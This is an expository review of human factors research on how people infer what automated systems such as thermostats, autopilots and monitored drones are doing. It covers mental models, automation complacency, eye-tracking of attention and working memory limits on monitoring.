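# How people infer what an automated system is doing and why when their attention is limited

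## What it takes to know why an automated system acts

Automation is a machine or program that does all or part of a task a person would otherwise do. An autopilot holds an aircraft's altitude, a lane-keeping system steers a car, and an AI agent (a program that uses a language model to take actions on a computer) books a trip or edits code. The person who used to do the work often stays on to monitor the system, which means watching it act by itself in order to notice when it needs correction. That person has to judge what the system is doing and why, which is a judgement manual work seldom requires.

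Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have examined how people judge what an automated system is doing and why for half a century, mostly in cockpits, control rooms and simulations of them. The basic difficulty also appears with the household thermostat, a far simpler device that people adjust without training.

### Two theories of one dial

Kempton (1986), in *Two Theories of Home Heat Control*, described two theories that Michigan residents held about how their thermostats worked. He drew on interviews with 30 households about energy use in general, and on eight more focused interviews, with 12 people, about comfort and the thermostat. In the feedback theory, the thermostat switches the furnace on when the room is colder than the setting and off when the room reaches it, and the furnace runs at a constant rate while it is on. In the valve theory, the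 dial works like a tap, so a higher setting makes more heat flow per minute. Heating engineers consider the feedback theory simplified but essentially correct, and the valve theory wrong.

The clearest valve theorist was "Bill", a well-educated man in his thirties who compared the dial to a car's gas pedal. He thought the householder kept the temperature steady by finding the setting at which the heat coming in equals the heat leaking out. He remembered that the vents in his childhood home felt hotter at higher settings. He said he did not know how thermostats work, but he gave a complete account of one, with matching rules for operating it.

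Two of the 12 people gave the valve theory in full, and at least three more gave it in part. Kempton also drew on a Welsh study of 38 homes, in which 62% of residents said a cold house would warm up faster with the thermostat turned all the way up, and on unpublished data from 43 college students, of whom 24% to 46% would turn the dial past the temperature they wanted. From these small samples, he made a rough estimate that 25% to 50% of Americans used at least part of the valve theory. *Case studies of mental models in home heat control*, a later study of British homes, classified people's thermostat models under his feedback theory and also found distinct and inaccurate models of the heating system as a whole.

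For much of what a householder does, the two theories make the same prediction, that turning the dial up will leave the house warmer. They differ in a handful of situations, and the correct theory does not always do better in them.

| Situation | On the valve theory | On the feedback theory | What happens with an on-off furnace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dial set higher and left there | Warmer house, more fuel | Warmer house; the theory alone does not settle fuel use | Warmer house, more fuel, because a warmer house loses more heat |
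| Cold house, dial turned to full | Reaches the wanted temperature sooner | Reaches it no sooner, then overshoots | Reaches it no sooner, then overshoots |
| Colder weather, dial left alone | House gets colder | Temperature holds | Temperature holds near the thermostat; outlying rooms often get colder |
| Dial turned down overnight | Saves fuel | Some people conclude that reheating cancels the saving | Saves fuel |
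| Furnace starts and stops at night, nobody near the dial | No explanation | Normal operation | Normal operation |

One woman said her husband opposed turning the thermostat down overnight because reheating the house and every object in it would burn more fuel than leaving the dial alone. He understood the thermostat's switch but not how heat escapes through the walls, so a better model of one component led him to a worse answer about the fuel bill. Valve theorists easily reach the correct answer, that turning the dial down saves fuel, because they mistakenly think the dial controls the rate of heat flow.

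How people set a thermostat is weak evidence of which theory they hold about it. Bill believed that a high setting would warm the house faster, but he sometimes avoided one because he thought it wasteful, and then he used the thermostat exactly as a feedback theorist would. Princeton researchers had recorded hourly settings for two years in 26 New Jersey townhouses. In one house the setting changed mainly at waking, mealtimes and bedtime, while in another it changed at least hourly whenever someone was awake. Kempton attributed the second pattern to a valve theory, but he could not interview either household, and he conceded that family members fighting over the temperature would produce the same pattern.

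### Model, expectation and cue

Both theories are explicit models. A person with an explicit model represents a system's internal states and rules, and can use them to work out what the system will do in a new situation. The model doesn't have to be correct (Bill's was not), and the person doesn't have to be able to name its parts.

Many people heat a house without understanding how the heating works. They may have only an expectation, which is a prediction based on the system's past behavior rather than its rules. For example, they may expect the living room to be warm within an hour tonight because it always has been. Or they may rely on a cue, an observable feature that they take as a sign of how the system works or how good it is, such as warm air at the vent or the rumble of the furnace. With software, the cue may be an error, a delay or a confident tone.

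Suppose someone comes home on a January evening, sets the thermostat to 68°F and predicts that the house will be warm by dinner. A person with a feedback theory of the thermostat would predict this by reasoning that the furnace will run until the room reaches 68. A person with a good memory for past evenings would extrapolate from them, and a person who heard the furnace start would make the prediction immediately. All three would be right, and an observer couldn't tell from the prediction or the movement of the dial which method the person had used.

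The more reliable an automated system is, meaning the larger the share of cases in which it is right, the less often its user learns that the grounds for a judgement were poor. A run of good results can still build a good deal of trust.

*Mental Models in Human-Computer Interaction*, a US National Research Council report from the late 1980s, defined a mental model as something a person can "run" with trial inputs before choosing an action. It acknowledged that there was little evidence that people have and use such models. Much of the support came from users' own accounts, which may be rationalisations after the fact. The report called for experiments in which a person with a model would behave differently from one who had memorised a sequence of steps.

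### Tests that separate them

The most direct test of whether people know why a system acts is a situation they have not met before. In *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device*, Kieras and Bovair (1983) taught 40 people to make a light flash on a small panel of switches, buttons and lights. Half of them learned ten procedures by rote. The other half, the model group, first learned how the panel supposedly worked. They were told that it fired the phasers of the starship Enterprise, and that power flowed through a booster into two accumulators, either of which could feed the phaser bank. A week later, the groups differed little when the device worked normally. The rote group got 95% and 87% right on the two standard procedures, and the model group got 99% and 97%. The gap was larger when a fault made part of the taught procedure pointless. The model group skipped the useless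 steps 48% of the time, compared with 16% for the rote group.

In a second experiment, with only five people in each group, Kieras and Bovair taught no procedures and asked people to find them. Those with the model needed an average of 7.4 actions to find a procedure that takes at least seven. Four of the five without it began with a procedure that takes at least five, and they needed 26. When the device then began to malfunction, the group without the model averaged 23 actions per fault on the first run, and the model group averaged nine. By the third run, the group without the model averaged about eight, the same as the model group on its second. After that much practice, an observer could not have told from the number of actions who understood the device. Similarly, *Mental Models in Human-Computer Interaction* describes a calculator study by Halasz and Moran in which people who had learned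 how the calculator worked inside performed the same as the others on standard problems but better on novel ones.

Another test is to ask what would change the output. If someone held a lit candle under the thermostat, what would the furnace do? On the feedback theory, it would shut off and the rest of the house would cool. On the valve theory, nothing would happen. A person who only expects the furnace to behave as it has before has no past experience to answer from. But such questions can lead people to form the very model they are meant to detect. Among the students who imagined entering a cold house, the share who would set the dial above the temperature they wanted varied with the analogous cases researchers had asked about beforehand. Bill, pressed to explain why his parents' furnace switched itself on at night, came up with a partial feedback theory on the spot. Seven months later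 he told Kempton, "I discovered it for the moment, but later forgot it." He thought he had probably gone back to using the thermostat as before. A fluent answer shows what a person can work out when asked, which may be more than they use when operating the system.

A third possibility is to change the mechanism but keep the surface the same. Some newer furnaces have a modulating gas valve, which varies the flame instead of only turning it on and off. The blog post *thermostats mental models and physics* (2013) mentions its writer's own furnace of this kind and remarks that it made the valve theory relevant again. The dial on the wall can look the same, so anyone who judges by its appearance will judge as before. Anyone who relies on expectation will keep predicting the old warm-up times until they have experienced enough new ones. A person with an explicit model who hears that the burner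 now varies its output can revise the prediction before the furnace has run once. If nobody mentions the change, that person will also be wrong at first, but a single odd warm-up can suggest where to look and what else may have changed.

The remaining test adds a second task. This requires divided attention, the sharing of limited attention among simultaneous tasks, and takes up working memory, the small store in which people hold and use information over seconds. Working out the candle problem takes some of both, since a person must keep the setting, the temperature at the sensor and the state of the furnace in mind while stepping from one to the next. Hearing the furnace start takes very little of either. If mental arithmetic or a radio call spoils someone's answers about unfamiliar cases but not familiar ones, that person was probably running a model. If nothing suffers, the result is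 harder to interpret, because the person may not have been using a model or may know it so well that running it takes little effort.

A heavier workload also draws people's eyes away from the automation, which complicates experiments of this kind. Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2017), in *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, review a flight-simulation study in which people missed many of the automation's failures when they had other tasks, but not when monitoring was their only task. A count of missed failures cannot show whether those people stopped reasoning about the automation or simply didn't look at it.

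### Skill, rule and knowledge

Jens Rasmussen, an engineer at Risø National Laboratory in Denmark, spent years studying when plant operators reason about a system at all. His *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge* (1983) distinguishes three levels at which people control their actions. At the skill level, people act smoothly without conscious control, as in riding a bicycle. At the rule level, a familiar sign triggers a procedure that has worked before or that someone else has taught them. Only the knowledge level involves forming an explicit goal and using a mental model of the system's structure to predict what a plan would do.

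His example is a flowmeter on a control panel. An operator who makes continuous small corrections to keep the needle on its set point is using the meter at the skill level. At the rule level, the operator follows an instruction to recalibrate the meter if the needle is not at a certain mark when the valve is closed. If the needle is still off after recalibration, the rule no longer helps, so the operator has to think about pipes and flows and may conclude that there is a leak.

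These levels describe how people control action, whereas model, expectation and cue describe what a judgement is based on, but the two schemes correspond fairly well. Knowledge-level control needs an explicit model. Rule-level control relies on cues, through rules that past experience has selected, and it fails when past experience is a poor guide. Rasmussen wrote that signs cannot be used to predict how a system will respond to an unfamiliar disturbance. He cited testimony from operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a reactor core partly melted in 1979. One operator told Congress that he had interpreted a high gauge reading according to the emergency procedure, which covered only the accidents that the designers had anticipated. No procedure had been written for what was happening, and another operator recalled that the crew was still trying to determine which one to follow.

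Rasmussen's stronger claim is that people avoid the knowledge level when a rule will do. His explanation is that people can attend to only a few elements of a problem at once, so they have to work through a web of causes one link at a time, and that they prefer strategies made of simple steps and seldom backtrack. The first evidence came from 40 records of electronics technicians thinking aloud while they looked for faults, described in *Outlines of a Hybrid Model of the Process Plant Operator* (Rasmussen, 1976). In normal workshop conditions, the technicians chained familiar search routines together "according to the law of least resistance", even where thinking about the readings they already had would have been quicker. When taking a measurement was unpleasant or risky, they reasoned carefully about how the equipment worked, which showed that they were able to. Rasmussen thought that plant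 operators, too, were usually able to reason this way, but might not do so under actual working conditions.

In *Ecological Interface Design*, Vicente and Rasmussen (1992) reviewed other people's studies and concluded that there is a "definite preference for lower levels of cognitive control", such as relying on the surface of a display. Two of the studies suggest that this isn't just because people lack deeper knowledge. Erik Hollnagel's participants were control engineers, yet they tended to treat an industrial process as if its physical layout matched the picture on the screen. In work by Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues, people estimated the chances of various failures from a diagram with some branches missing, and technical experts overlooked the missing causes much as novices did. The review gives weaker support for a general law. Several of its examples involve displays that left something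 out, so relying on the surface was bound to look bad, and Vicente and Rasmussen themselves say that the level a person uses depends on skill and the demands of the task. The lower level also isn't always worse. In an early experiment by Egon Brunswik, people who judged size by eye were seldom exactly right but always close, while those who calculated it were exactly right more often but gave answers that varied more than ten times as much.

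The Enterprise panel is a clearer case because the experimenters knew who had a model. One fault put the phaser bank itself out of action. The indicator for the main accumulator stayed lit, so anyone who consulted the model could have seen that trying the other accumulator was useless. About 80% of the people who had learned the model tried it anyway, compared with 90% of the rote group. Kieras and Bovair suggested that both groups had merged the various fault procedures into a single rule, which was to try the accumulator named in the instructions and then the other one. The model group had passed a test on the mechanism and had no competing task. People can therefore have an explicit model without using it, and the same could be true of a pilot who has learned what every flight mode does. When people judge what an automated system is doing and why, do they run an explicit model, go by expectation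 or rely on cues, and does a load on their attention change which of these they do?

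## Dividing attention between automation and other tasks

People who are busy with another task can judge what an automated system is currently doing only from memory. They have no new readings to apply an explicit model to, and they can't use display cues they don't see. How people reason about automation therefore depends first on how often they look at it and what makes them stop looking.

### Three tasks, one of them automated

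Most later work starts from *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), which used a simplified flight simulation on a desktop computer. It tested 40 people across two experiments, in four 30-minute sessions. In the first experiment, participants had to keep a drifting marker on target by hand, manage the fuel in a set of tanks, and watch engine gauges for malfunctions, all at once. An automated routine detected and corrected most malfunctions, and participants had to notice and respond to the ones it missed.

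In this study, reliability was the share of engine malfunctions that the automated routine caught. It stayed constant for some people, either low (about 56%) or high (about 88%), and switched between the two levels every ten minutes for others. People using the constant routine detected 33% of the malfunctions it missed, compared with 82% for people using the variable one. This difference appeared after about 20 minutes of using the automation.

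Average reliability can't explain a gap that large, because the alternating automation switched between the same two reliability levels used for the constant automation. A better explicit model of the automation is also an unlikely explanation, since watching reliability rise and fall reveals little about how the routine works. The alternating group did, however, see a performance record that kept changing.

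In the second experiment, participants had only the gauges to monitor, and their detection of failures rose to nearly 100%, however reliable the routine was. This result is arguably the more informative one, because someone watching only the gauges had as much reason to trust the routine as someone doing three tasks. If misplaced confidence were enough to make people miss failures, it should have done so here too. But detection was so close to perfect that reliability had no room to make a visible difference, and a harder monitoring task might have shown one.

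Parasuraman and his co-authors called the pattern complacency. Automation complacency means checking automation less than a stated standard requires, and so missing its failures or finding them late. The detection rates show that people missed failures, but not how often they checked or how often they should have. Both gaps led to long disputes.

May and colleagues found in 1993 that people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable. Even with unreliable automation, though, they did worse than people who monitored the engines without automation.

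An autopilot may work for months without trouble, so a routine that fails many times in an afternoon does not represent it well. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) therefore had the automation fail only once in a 30-minute session. About half of the people who had all three tasks missed that failure, partly because people don't expect a first failure. People were better at detecting engine malfunctions when the engines were under manual control.

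Professionals show the effect too. Galster and Parasuraman (2001) found that general aviation pilots noticed fewer engine malfunctions with an automated alerting system than when they checked the engines themselves. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the existing experiments and concluded that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention, that it affects both experts and novices, and that simple practice does not eliminate it.

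Temporarily returning an automated task to a person helps them monitor the automation. *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) compared two ways of deciding when to return the task, and both improved monitoring. One used a model of when a person would need the task back, and the other responded to the person's actual performance.

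All of this may require very little understanding from the monitor. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) describes a simulated operator made of a network of simple units whose connections change with experience. The simulation reproduces the basic complacency effect and the effects of variable reliability, task complexity and the occasional return of control. It can't prove that people work the same way, but it does mean that the pattern of misses alone is no evidence that the monitors were reasoning about the automation's rules.

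More recent experiments have given people more than one kind of automation to monitor. In *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure Detection*, Bowden and colleagues (2025) studied simulated air traffic control with two aids, one of which did more of the controller's work than the other. They concluded that having both could help when the more powerful aid failed and the simpler one kept working, but could make things worse if both failed. A second aid is useful to a busy person because it saves them a check, but when it fails, they may miss an error that the check would have caught.

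### Where the eyes go

Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) tracked air traffic controllers' eye movements as they searched a simulated radar display for aircraft on conflicting paths, with and without an aid that pointed out conflicts. When the aid failed to flag a conflict, the controllers were worse at detecting it than when they worked without the aid. Those who missed it had looked at the radar less often than those who caught it, so the misses were at least partly due to looking less.

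Duley and colleagues (1997) used the same kind of multitask simulation but laid the automated task over the manual one, so that both sat in central vision. People still missed the automation's failures. Looking in the right direction is evidently not enough to notice a failure, so a record of someone's gaze gives only an upper limit on how much of the automation they took in. This also casts doubt on designers' usual remedy of moving the important gauge to the middle of the screen.

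Many people monitor several automated systems at once, and they don't necessarily pay more attention to the less reliable ones. Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment*, had 96 people supervise several automated displays at once, with reliabilities of 70%, 85% and 95%. Everyone worked under both low and high workload, and they detected fewer failures when the workload was high. They looked at the displays about equally throughout the experiment, and their success at detecting failures barely changed with reliability.

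If events were equally common on all the displays, the 70% display would go wrong six times as often as the 95% one. A person who had learned each display's record could have used that difference. Foroughi and his co-authors take the result to mean that people by default trust or distrust a set of automated displays as a whole. Alternatively, participants may have been unable to learn several separate failure rates while also doing the task. Either way, they did not act as if they had a separate, accurate expectation for each display.

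They also overlooked the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms. A false alarm is a report of an event that hasn't happened, and a miss is a failure to report one that has. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* describes a distinction by Meyer that helps to explain the difference. People can depend on an alarm by responding when it sounds, and also by assuming that all is well when it is silent. A false alarm brings them to the display, where they can see the error. A miss gives them no reason to look, so they find it only if they check unprompted, which people seldom do when they have other tasks.

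Airline crews include a second pilot whose job is to monitor, a safeguard that most laboratory participants lack. Jarvis (2017), in *Concurrent Pilot Instrument Monitoring in the Automated Multi-Crew Airline Cockpit*, recorded the eye movements of 17 Boeing 737 crews in a full-motion simulator. Each crew flew four realistic segments, swapping the flying and monitoring roles, with the autopilot on or off. Jarvis analysed 375 stretches of manoeuvring before the aircraft picked up the radio beam that leads to the runway.

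With the autopilot off, the flying pilot spent a mean of 212.8 seconds looking at the attitude indicator, which displays the aircraft's pitch and bank. With it on, the mean fell to 47.8 seconds, which is reasonable because the autopilot was holding the attitude. But the monitoring pilot also looked at the instrument less, for 39.8 seconds instead of 58.5. Together, the two pilots spent about two-thirds less time looking at it. Both shifted attention to the navigation display, where the flying pilot's viewing time rose from 18 seconds to 52.5 and the monitoring pilot's from 36.4 to 50.5. With the autopilot on, the two pilots had nearly the same pattern of looking.

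Jarvis calls this parallel monitoring and suggests that it may explain some accidents that investigators attributed to inadequate monitoring. He measured where the pilots looked, not whether they missed anything, so the link to accidents is a hypothesis. His finding does weaken the assumption that two monitors check independently. If each crew member independently has a 10% chance of missing a fault, both will miss it 1% of the time, but that figure could be close to 10% if they neglect the same instrument for the same reason.

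Incident reports also link monitoring failures to competing tasks. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019) describes Jones and Endsley's analysis of 143 incidents that aircrews and controllers reported to a confidential US safety scheme between 1986 and 1992. Failure to monitor was the largest category of error, and the most frequent reason for it was distraction by another task. Over-reliance on automation was a separate, less common reason. Gawron's example is the Eastern Air Lines crash near Miami in December 1972, in which the crew were occupied with a landing-gear light and did not notice that the autopilot had stopped holding the aircraft's altitude. The incident findings agree with the experiments but are weaker evidence, because they depend on what people chose to report and how analysts coded it.

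### How many looks there are

Whether any of these people checked too little depends on how much they could check and how much they needed to. In the 1960s John Senders worked out a way to calculate how much checking is needed, and he and his colleagues studied it for NASA. *An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers* (Senders, Elkind and colleagues, 1966) treated a person watching dials as someone who samples several signals, one at a time.

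The calculation comes from communication theory. A signal's bandwidth, W, is the frequency of its fastest component, in cycles per second. An observer needs about 2W separate readings per second to reconstruct the signal. A pointer that swings back and forth once every two seconds has a bandwidth of 0.5, so an observer needs to look at it about once per second. Someone who looks less often can mistake a fast swing for a slow drift.

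People roughly follow the rule, looking more often at faster dials. Senders found that the rate at which people look at a dial increases linearly with its bandwidth. Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter repeated the work with modern eye-tracking equipment and got very similar results (*Visual sampling processes revisited*, 2018). *On Senders's models of visual sampling behavior* (Eisma, Hancock and de Winter, 2020) describes the three models Senders used for this behavior. In the periodic model, people look at each dial at regular intervals. In the random constrained model, they choose the next dial at random, but are more likely to look at faster ones. In the conditional model, the next look depends on the last reading, so people look again sooner at a dial whose pointer was near its limit.

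All three assume that people have learned how fast each dial moves, so expectation guides where they look. *Expectancy or Salience?* (2023), another replication, found that visual salience (how much a thing stands out) also influences where people look. A conspicuous dial can therefore draw attention away from a less noticeable one that needs it more.

The rule can also be used to work out what happens when a person looks too few times. Suppose a person has three gauges, with the invented bandwidths below, and each look takes half a second, including eye movement.

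| Gauge | Bandwidth (cycles per second) | Looks needed per second | Share if only one look per second is available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil pressure | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.56 |
| Fuel flow | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.33 |
| Oil temperature | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.11 |
| All three | | 1.8 | 1.0 |

With no other task, this person can make two looks per second and needs 1.8 to monitor the three gauges, so they can just keep up. A steering task that takes half the looks leaves one per second for the gauges. If the person divides these remaining looks in proportion to what each gauge needs, every gauge gets 56% of the looks it requires, and the person will sometimes misread each of them.

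If automation takes over the oil pressure, the other two gauges still need 0.8 looks per second. That leaves 0.2 looks per second for the automated gauge, or one look every five seconds, although it needs one every second. If the automation fails and the fault shows for ten seconds, the person will see it. If faults show for only two seconds, the person would miss 60% of them, even without wasting any looks.

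### Whether rare checking is a mistake

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in *Attention and Complacency* (2000) that a missed signal does not show that someone was complacent, because even a person who divides attention in the best possible way will miss some. To show complacency, a researcher has to work out how often the person should have looked and show that they looked less often. Without such a standard, they wrote, calling behaviour complacent is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals" (quoted in *Complacency*, an Aerossurance article on accident investigation).

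In their argument, looking at the automation is worthwhile when pL is greater than c, where p is the chance that a look will find a failure, L is the loss that finding it prevents, and c is the loss that looking causes in the person's other tasks. As automation becomes more reliable, p falls. If the automation is perfect, p is zero, so an ideal monitor would never look at it.

This account predicts some of the laboratory results. When monitoring was the only task, c was close to zero, and people caught nearly every failure. People also caught more failures when the automation was less reliable and p was higher. In the 1993 experiment, the automated routine left about 44% of malfunctions uncorrected at the low-reliability setting and about 12% at the high-reliability setting, so a look was worth roughly three and a half times as much at the low setting.

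The difference between constant and variable reliability is harder to explain in this way. Average p was about the same in both arrangements, yet people detected 33% of failures when reliability was constant and 82% when it varied. Variable reliability does give people a further reason to look, which is to find out how well the automation is currently working. But people with variable automation had the same gauges and the same two manual tasks as everyone else, and they still had enough attention to catch most failures. A shortage of looks like the one in the three-gauge example therefore cannot be the whole reason why the others caught only a third. Looking less could still have been a reasonable choice if extra looks would have harmed their other tasks enough.

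Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, tried to supply the standard that Moray and Inagaki had asked for. They calculated the best way to divide looks among the tasks in a flight simulation, one of which was automated, and assigned a penalty to each departure from it. They then applied this calculation to data from an earlier experiment. People whose automation had constant, high reliability incurred larger penalties than the others, which fits complacency. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, which Bagheri and Jamieson considered inconsistent with complacency as the explanation of their poor performance, presumably because people who are growing complacent should get worse.

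They also calculated that the best strategy was the same whatever the automation's reliability. This seems to contradict the inequality, which implies that a more reliable system needs fewer looks. But the best strategy would not depend on reliability if the monitor had to catch every failure. If a failure stays visible for ten seconds, the monitor must look at least every ten seconds to catch them all, whether failures come once a minute or once a year. If the monitor only has to balance the benefits of looking against the drawbacks, the gaps between looks can grow as failures become rarer.

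How we should judge a monitor depends on which standard applies. The even spread of looks that Foroughi and colleagues recorded is defensible for someone who must catch every failure, but inefficient for someone who wants to catch as many as possible with limited looks. Something like the first standard often applies to pilots and reactor operators, because L is enormous, but not to someone checking an automated spelling correction.

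Another way to test whether neglecting automation is a sensible trade is to check whether the people who monitor it worst do better at their other tasks. Gawron describes a study by Prinzel and colleagues (2001) in which 40 undergraduates did the same mix of monitoring, tracking and fuel management in two 40-minute sessions. They also filled in a questionnaire about how readily they rely on everyday automation, such as cash machines. The half with the higher scores were worse at both monitoring and tracking. Questionnaire scores correlated at about 0.71 with how often people reported everyday lapses, such as failing to notice road signs.

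That looks more like general inattention than a sensible tradeoff. But the study compared different kinds of people, and a generally inattentive person might still be dividing limited attention as well as possible. The superimposed display is a second difficulty for a purely visual version of Moray and Inagaki's argument, because people still missed failures when they barely had to move their eyes. The argument is consistent with this result if c includes the mental effort of taking in a reading as well as the time it takes to look, but an eye tracker can't measure that effort.

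Some missed failures are unavoidable when people have too much to watch, and it is unfair to blame those misses on attitude. But steady automation also led people to miss many failures that others caught with the same workload and automation that was equally reliable but less steady. The evidence is mixed on whether trust predicts who misses such failures.

### Complacency as a label

Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel raised a more basic objection in *Human Factors and Folk Models* (2004). They argued that complacency is a folk label, an everyday psychological idea presented as a technical term. On their account, it replaces one broad term with others, such as overconfidence or contentment, whereas a scientific explanation would break the behaviour down into measurable processes. It is also hard to disprove, because an investigator infers complacency from the fact that a crew missed something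 and then uses it to explain why they missed it.

The use of "complacency" outside the laboratory largely supports him. The US reporting scheme whose incidents Jones and Endsley analysed defines it as "self-satisfaction" that may lead to a lack of vigilance, which an investigator would have trouble observing. Aerossurance notes that one widely used system for classifying accidents lists complacency without defining it. In an investigation of accidents and near misses among British railway track workers, "complacency and over familiarity" was the most common factor, at 75%. In one of those near misses, near Doncaster in 2015, the team had walked back along a line that was open to trains without incident, and after lunch they assumed they could do it again. All of them agreed afterwards that complacency had played a part, but no automation was involved and nobody had failed to monitor a display.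 They had relied on an expectation formed from a single success, which explains more about the near miss than the word "complacency" does.

In 2008, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens defended a group of concepts that Dekker and others had attacked, including trust in automation and situation awareness (a person's knowledge of what is happening around them and what will happen next). They argued that researchers measure these concepts separately from the performance the concepts are meant to explain, and that the concepts make predictions that could turn out false.

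Experiments support the claim that people miss automation's failures because other tasks compete for their attention better than accident reports do. The claim would have been weakened if people had missed as many failures when monitoring was their only task, but they missed fewer. Eye-tracking data also measure how often people check the automation, whether or not they miss a failure. Most of the early experiments didn't state how often people should have checked, and on this point Moray and Inagaki's criticism is stronger than Dekker's. An investigator can address both criticisms by reporting how often a crew looked at an instrument and how often the job required it, and by finding out what the crew was doing instead.

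## Working memory and sustained attention

A person who checks an automated system often enough can still lose track of what it is doing. Suppose an autopilot is taking an aircraft down to 10,000 feet. To follow what it is doing, the pilot has to know its mode (the setting that determines which rules it follows), its goal (the target altitude), and its inputs, such as the current altitude and rate of descent. The pilot also needs some idea of what should happen next: the aircraft should start to level off a little above 10,000 feet.

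A pilot may react late because they didn't look at the altitude, because they looked but forgot the figure after taking a radio call, or because they remembered it but didn't work out that, at that rate of descent, the aircraft should already be levelling off. An investigator can't tell these causes apart from reaction time alone. An eye tracker can show whether the pilot looked. An experimenter can test memory by blanking the display and asking for the altitude, and test reasoning by supplying the altitude and asking what the autopilot will do. Gouraud and colleagues use Endsley and Kiris's older division into perceiving what is happening, understanding it and thinking ahead, which has no separate category for forgetting.

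### Nine values and about four places

The traditional estimate of working memory capacity, seven items, comes from a 1956 paper by George Miller. In *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (2001), Nelson Cowan argued that Miller had meant seven as a rough estimate and that the real limit is three to five chunks, or about four on average. A chunk is whatever a person stores as a single unit, such as a digit or a familiar phrase. Information in working memory lasts only about 15 to 20 seconds unless the person rehearses it, according to *Expanded taxonomies of human memory*, a 2025 review.

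Keeping track of a single system's mode, goal, one input and expected next step would fill those four places. Pilots seldom have to remember all of that, because the display shows most of it. Memory matters when they are looking elsewhere or have to combine readings from several locations.

Suppose one person supervises three delivery drones and wants to know whether each will get back to base. That depends on each drone's distance from base, speed and battery charge, so the person has nine changing values to track. If they remember four of the nine at random, the chance of having all three values for at least one drone is one in seven. If they remember five, it is a little over a third. They could deliberately remember all three values for one drone, but would then have only one or two values for the other two drones combined.

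Superbia-Guimarães and Cowan (2026), in *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes*, ran an experiment close to this case. They showed 61 people sets of one or three items, each item for a quarter of a second, and asked them to reproduce every set in order. With two sets of three, such as three colours and then three shapes, people recalled an average of about 3.9 of the six items. With four sets of three, they recalled about 4.6 of the 12. The drones have nine values, which is between six and 12, so a reasonable guess is that a person would remember four or five. The true figure may be lower, because people recalled only about 3.5 of six items when both sets were of the same kind, and the drones' values are three distances, three speeds and three charges. These values also keep changing, so one that the person remembers correctly may already be out of date.

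People can also remember a value but assign it to the wrong item. In *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, Oberauer (2019) reports two experiments in which people made more errors as a list of words grew longer, mostly by choosing another word from the same list. They very rarely chose a word that had not been on it. A drone supervisor might remember that one battery is at 20% but assign the figure to the wrong drone. Even if the rest of their reasoning was sound, they would then call back that drone instead of the one that is running low.

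Experience reduces the number of items to remember by combining several values into one chunk. Superbia-Guimarães and Cowan describe earlier work with familiar triads such as "leather brief case", where people held about three or four chunks regardless of how many words each contained. Someone who has watched hundreds of drones return might store "halfway back, cruising speed, half charge" as a single chunk, "normal return". Three normal returns would then take up three places in working memory instead of nine.

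A newcomer can't save as much memory just by deciding to think of each drone as a unit. In the 2026 experiment, people had to form their groups on the spot, and their recall of the first set fell as the number of other sets and the number of items in them rose. Grouping also saves the least memory when a drone's values fit no familiar pattern, which probably means that drone is the one that has a problem. "Normal return" is also an expectation, which someone can use without keeping in mind how the battery limits the range. Limited memory therefore gives even a knowledgeable monitor a reason to rely on expectation while things are going well.

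### When a second thing fails

A person dealing with one fault has less capacity left for the next. In *Reaction times to consecutive automation failures*, Jipp (2016) had 85 people monitor automated aircraft functions, in some cases with a second failure soon after the first. People reacted more slowly to the second failure, a delay known as cognitive lock-up. Those who scored higher on standard tests of working memory and sustained attention reacted slightly faster to the first failure, and their advantage was larger for the second.

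*Personnel selection, training could mitigate effects of cognitive lock-up in automation operators* (2016), a summary from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, describes a study of students aged 18 to 39 who watched displays similar to those of an Airbus A320. The autopilot failed first, and then one of three engines. Since the failures differed in kind as well as in order, the engine failure may have been harder to notice or deal with, which could explain some of the delay. The reaction times also don't show whether the slower students were still looking at the autopilot display or had seen the engine warning and forgotten it.

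A US Air Force meta-analysis covers a wider range of tasks. In *An Investigation of Aptitude Requirements for Human Operators in Human-Automation Interaction*, Brady, Shermadou and colleagues (2020) pooled correlations from earlier studies between people's abilities and their performance on tasks assisted by automation, on monitoring tasks such as vigilance tests, and on multitasking tests.

| Ability | Performance with automation | Monitoring | Multitasking |
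|---|---|---|---|
| Working memory | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Attention control, by questionnaire | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Fluid intelligence (reasoning about new problems) | No studies found | 0.40 | 0.42 |

Spatial ability had the highest correlation with performance using automation, at 0.52. A correlation of 0.43 means that working memory scores account for about 18% of the variation between people, and a correlation of 0.31 means about 10%. These correlations are respectable for psychology, but they leave most of the variation unexplained. Personality had weaker effects. Conscientious people did somewhat better at monitoring (0.19) but very slightly worse at multitasking (−0.07).

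### Storage or control of attention

In standard working memory tests, people usually have to remember items while doing another task between them. A high score may therefore reflect a large memory capacity or an ability to stay on task despite the interruptions. In *The Relevance of Attention Control, Not Working Memory, in Human Factors*, Pak, McLaughlin and Engle (2023) argue that researchers should directly measure the ability to stay on task, which they call attention control and define as the general ability to regulate one's own information processing in pursuit of a goal. They recommend tests that take three minutes each.

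In *The Role of Attention Control in Automation Performance*, a dissertation that Pak supervised at Clemson University, Textor (2023) tested the idea with automation that supplied either information or a decision. In the first study, people with better working memory made more accurate decisions with information automation, but not with decision automation. Textor attributes the difference to attention control, because decision automation disproportionately helped people who had little of it. In most conditions of the second study, attention control predicted accuracy beyond what working memory predicted.

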